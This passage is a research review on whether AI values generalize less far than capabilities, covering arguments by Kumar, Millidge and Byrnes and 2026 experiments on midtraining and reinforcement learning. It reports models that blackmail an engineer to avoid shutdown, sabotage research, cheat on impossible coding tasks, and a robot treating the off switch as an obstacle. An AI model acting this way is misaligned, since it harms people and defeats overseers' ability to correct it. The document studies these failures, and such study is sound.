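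Kumar's reply is that an aligned system needs only a pointer to something it already knows. If a model has learned a million concepts from text and one of them is what its owner wants, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick it out, however complicated the concept is. As an example, Kumar notes that training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to write summaries cost only thousands. But the answers have to pick out the right concept, and raters' labels may better fit a similar one, such as what the owner would approve of at a glance.

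Another argument is that feedback on competence is more consistent and reliable than feedback on values. Part of this advantage comes from quantity, since data about the world are cheaper and more plentiful than data about people's preferences. Equal amounts of data would remove that part. The rest comes from accuracy and would remain, because more ratings do not correct a rater's systematic errors.

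Kumar also argues that accepting correction, which alignment requires, conflicts with skill at planning around obstacles. A competent robot has to get around a shut door or a chair in its way, and its owner's hand reaching for the off switch is an obstacle too. Better data would not remove this conflict, because it lies in the goal itself. A reward function that rewards the robot for stopping could be perfectly identifiable and still be hard to combine with good planning.

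An August 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire adds two more arguments. The first is that general ability improves a model's score on almost any training task, so developers can produce it by accident. If they mean to train a model on weather records but load the Spanish Wikipedia instead, the model still gains knowledge. Mistakes in data about values do more harm. If raters reward agreeableness over sincerity, the model with the best score will be agreeable, and a model that held its makers' values would score worse.

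This argument depends on wrong labels, so it doesn't apply when the labels are accurate. It also compares general knowledge with a particular set of values. The model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia gained general knowledge but learned little about the weather, the subject its developers wanted it to learn. Training on the wrong data prevents a model from learning a particular body of knowledge just as it prevents it from learning a particular set of values. A fair defence of the essay is that developers want general ability more than any particular fact, but they do want particular values.

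The second argument is about what a capable model does with its own mistakes. Suppose training has left a model with a habit of starting the answer to every logarithm problem with a 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the fault and drop the habit. Now suppose that training in kindness has also left it with a taste for making people dependent on it. This taste doesn't make any calculation fail. If the model notices it, the model's current values determine whether it drops the taste, drops the kindness or blends the two. The essay compares this to people, who try to calm their evolved nerves before a maths test but don't give up contraception because evolution favours reproduction.

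This argument is close to "reality hits back", since the bridge provides a new label for logarithms but none for kindness. But the model might also correct its logarithm without new data, by checking whether it contradicts other results. The same kind of check could reveal a contradiction between two of its values, but not which one should be revised. This argument seems the hardest to answer, because it requires only a small initial error, whatever the cause.

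| Argument | What it concerns | Would it survive equal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and the world have shorter descriptions than values | Inductive bias | Yes |
| Data about the world are more plentiful | Amount of data | No |
| Feedback on competence is more reliable | Wrong labels | Yes, unless the labels are also accurate |
| Getting round obstacles conflicts with accepting correction | Content of the goal | Yes |
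| General ability improves almost any score | Wrong labels | Yes, unless the labels are also accurate |
| Capable agents correct their mistakes but not their values | Self-correction | Yes, unless feedback after training is also equal |
| The objective is a free parameter | Ambiguity | Only if the labels leave the objective open |

### Millidge's case for the opposite view

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. He started from a passing remark, in a paper on training language models, that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. He gave several reasons to think this holds widely.

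Developers usually make a reward model by adding a small network, or even a single layer, to a general language model, and this works well without much effort. Language models also seem to judge whether an action is ethical about as well as people do. A judge can also be cautious when it is unsure. For example, a robot that isn't sure whether its owner would mind losing an earring can assume so and leave it on the floor, but if it isn't sure how to reach the dock, it has to try something. In mathematics, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one.

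Millidge sees the same pattern in people. Their problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it, and rarely from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one. Small children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.

He also argues that people love to discuss their values, so a model could learn them with almost no extra training as it learns to predict text. He concludes that AI systems are unlikely to misunderstand our values as they become more capable. He leaves open which values developers should choose and exactly how to instil them. He also accepts that an agent that searches hard for high scores may find the reward model's mistakes.

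Most of these reasons are about judging versus acting, whereas point 21 is about goals versus knowledge of the world. In the robot's case, Millidge compares the reward model with the policy. But like a reward model, a dynamics model doesn't have to find a plan, since it only predicts what a given action would do. Reward models could therefore generalize further than policies and still less far than dynamics models. The small scoring layer supports Kumar's pointer idea, because most of the computation happens in the general model underneath. Yet reward models that agree on familiar data can still give different summaries the highest score, so similar pointers can lead to different choices when something searches for high scores.

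The argument from abundant text is relevant to point 21. If values are simply part of a model's knowledge, they should generalize as far as the rest of it.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A con artist may understand his victims' values well and still act against them, and language models can do something similar. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, a model learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from models that went on to threaten him. In it, the model acknowledges that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but puts its assigned goal first.

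In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) produced a split between knowledge and behaviour in a controlled setting. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on documents, after a model has learned to predict general text and before developers train it to follow instructions. Here the documents described an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. Under a charter, the clerks must give each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, whatever that crew charges.

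After 190 million tokens of this midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air trained on 8,192 worked examples in which the Charter's choice was also the most profitable one. Baines and colleagues then tested it on cases where the two choices differed, with the Charter's crew costing about one and a half times as much on average. The model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Another copy, trained on the same examples but midtrained on documents about clerks who maximize profit, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

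The researchers then replaced 164 of the Charter model's examples, or 2%, with cases where the clerk chose profit over the Charter. The resulting model followed the Charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, its answers still showed knowledge of the Charter's clauses and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

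So Millidge may be right that text teaches models what people value, but the models won't necessarily act on that knowledge. Knowledge and behavior are still related. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The models that remembered the constitution better also tended to resort to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

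Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who assessed both sides in 2025, thinks each has a point. In Millidge's favour, people have clear preferences about things nobody can do yet. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against it, so a model with his preferences could apply them to things well beyond its own abilities. This leaves open whether those preferences would actually guide the model's actions, and whether they would still do so after its ideas had changed.

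Byrnes imagines a designer who built humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes and gave them drives that suited Africa at the time, such as a taste for sugar. If she came back today, she would find ice cream, contraception and video games. The drives are the same, but people have changed their surroundings so much that the drives now lead to different behaviour. Byrnes expects something similar from an AI that can come up with ideas, pick the good ones and build on them without help. Such an AI could keep improving its knowledge without new data, as mathematicians can in a locked room with pens and paper. Each advance would also give it options that its training in values never covered.

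Equal training data would not remove this worry, because the AI creates the new situations after training. Byrnes judged that the public models of early 2025 hardly worked this way, so their good behaviour could not show whether the worry was justified. He leans towards pessimism but says he is uncertain.

### What recent training experiments found

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether documents about AI affect how a model behaves. Models trained on stories and articles about well-behaved AIs chose the better of two actions about 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for models trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeated the test with a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AIs and another on 230,000 about bad ones, and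 gave a third no extra documents. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

The documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less. On multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of scenario, the three copies scored in the expected order. In seven tests of conversation, the "good" and "bad" copies scored about the same on five and each scored higher on one, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. When the models acted as agents, for example on impossible programming tasks that test whether a model will cheat, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have worked mainly by making alignment more salient.

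All three copies were equally good at graduate-level science questions and programming contests. The documents didn't teach science or programming, so these scores show only that the documents didn't harm those skills, not that knowledge lasted while values faded. Comparing knowledge with values would require a fourth copy, midtrained on the same number of documents about new facts, to see whether the facts faded too.

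Baines and colleagues came closer to this comparison. They midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They then fine-tuned the models on examples that used four of the language's rules but not four others. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size used the first four rules more and the other four less.

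The Charter experiment had a similar test, in which the examples used five clauses and left out two. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time after training on documents about the Charter and 19% after training on unrelated text. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. So what the models learned from documents carried over imperfectly for both a code of conduct and a programming language. The programming rules may have carried over less well, but Baines and colleagues did not design the two experiments as a comparison. The experiments used different measures and amounts of training, mostly with one run per condition.

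Rewarding good behaviour directly had a much wider effect. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs with invented conversations in which replies earned reward for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The new model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three.

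Another version had only health conversations in its 5%. It still did better on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, and its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. To find out whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible, Jagadeesh and colleagues reused the original conversations from all subjects but rewarded general helpfulness. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved results on seven. The model trained on the traits refused more requests on the tests of behaviour (24% against 13%), but even when neither model refused, it did better on 19 of 20 tests.

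Honesty in medical conversations therefore seems to have carried over to programming, further than we would expect most medical facts to. This is some evidence against the claim that values generalize less far than knowledge. But the researchers didn't train a matching model on 5% of new medical facts. They also accept that the same tendency towards honesty may underlie both the training conversations and many of the tests, which would make the tests more familiar than they look.

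Kutasov and colleagues found that values generalized well from some training data and poorly from other data. They tested whether models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime when tempted, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the AI resisted reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the scenes also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such scenes, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

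Three million tokens of a different kind of data did as well as those 85 million. In these conversations, a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking the rules. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on the temptation scenes, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from those scenes it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader kind of training.

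A mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, while most of the effect in OpenAI's study did not. This may be because Anthropic's later training aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's included no safety training.

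Ambiguity about which rule to learn could explain why narrow training on temptation scenes failed in distant situations, but it can't explain all of the model's failures. A scene in which an AI declines to sabotage a rival fits both "behave ethically" and "resist in scenes like this one". Including the AI's reasons in the scene helps to tell these rules apart. Under both rules, though, the model should resist in tests that closely resemble the training scenes, and it still gave in 15% of the time in those tests.

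| Study | Training in values | Measure of knowledge or ability | Comparable data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens of documents | Science and programming, which the documents did not teach | No |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about a charter, then worked examples | Rules of an invented programming language | Partly |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 5% of the reinforcement learning data | General tests of science, mathematics and programming | No |
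| Kutasov and colleagues | Conversations, documents and stories | Memory of the constitution itself | No |

### Why a gap does not identify its cause

Even if a model's values clearly generalized less far than its knowledge, ambiguous labels would be only one possible reason. Sparse labels, wrong labels, situations missing from the training data, or a bias toward simpler rules could produce the same gap.

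Inductive bias is particularly hard to rule out because researchers can't yet predict it well. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on each of 49 values separately and measured how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with how much training on one affected the other. A measure of the models' internal activity did better, at 0.45. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that how models generalize has repeatedly surprised researchers.

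The absence of a gap is just as hard to interpret. The 8,192 examples in the first Charter experiment fitted the Charter and profit equally well, and more examples of the same kind could not have distinguished between them. The model still followed the Charter 90% of the time because the documents had biased it that way. Someone who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the Charter could be identified as the objective from the examples alone.

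After the researchers changed 164 examples, profit was the only one of the two motives that fitted all 8,192, so the fall to 13% doesn't show that the model's values failed to last. The model mostly did what its labels indicated. If those 164 examples were mistakes, wrong labels caused the bad behaviour, and ambiguity had made the model's earlier good behaviour possible.

This experiment isolates the effect of ambiguity on values, because the number of examples stayed the same and only what could be inferred from them changed. But it lacks a matching test of knowledge. For that test, the researchers could give the same clerks documents that favour one formula for the length of a voyage, then 8,192 examples that fit both that formula and another. They would then replace 164 of the examples with ones that fit only the other formula. If the model switched formulas about as readily as it switched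 from the Charter to profit, ambiguity would be affecting knowledge and values alike.
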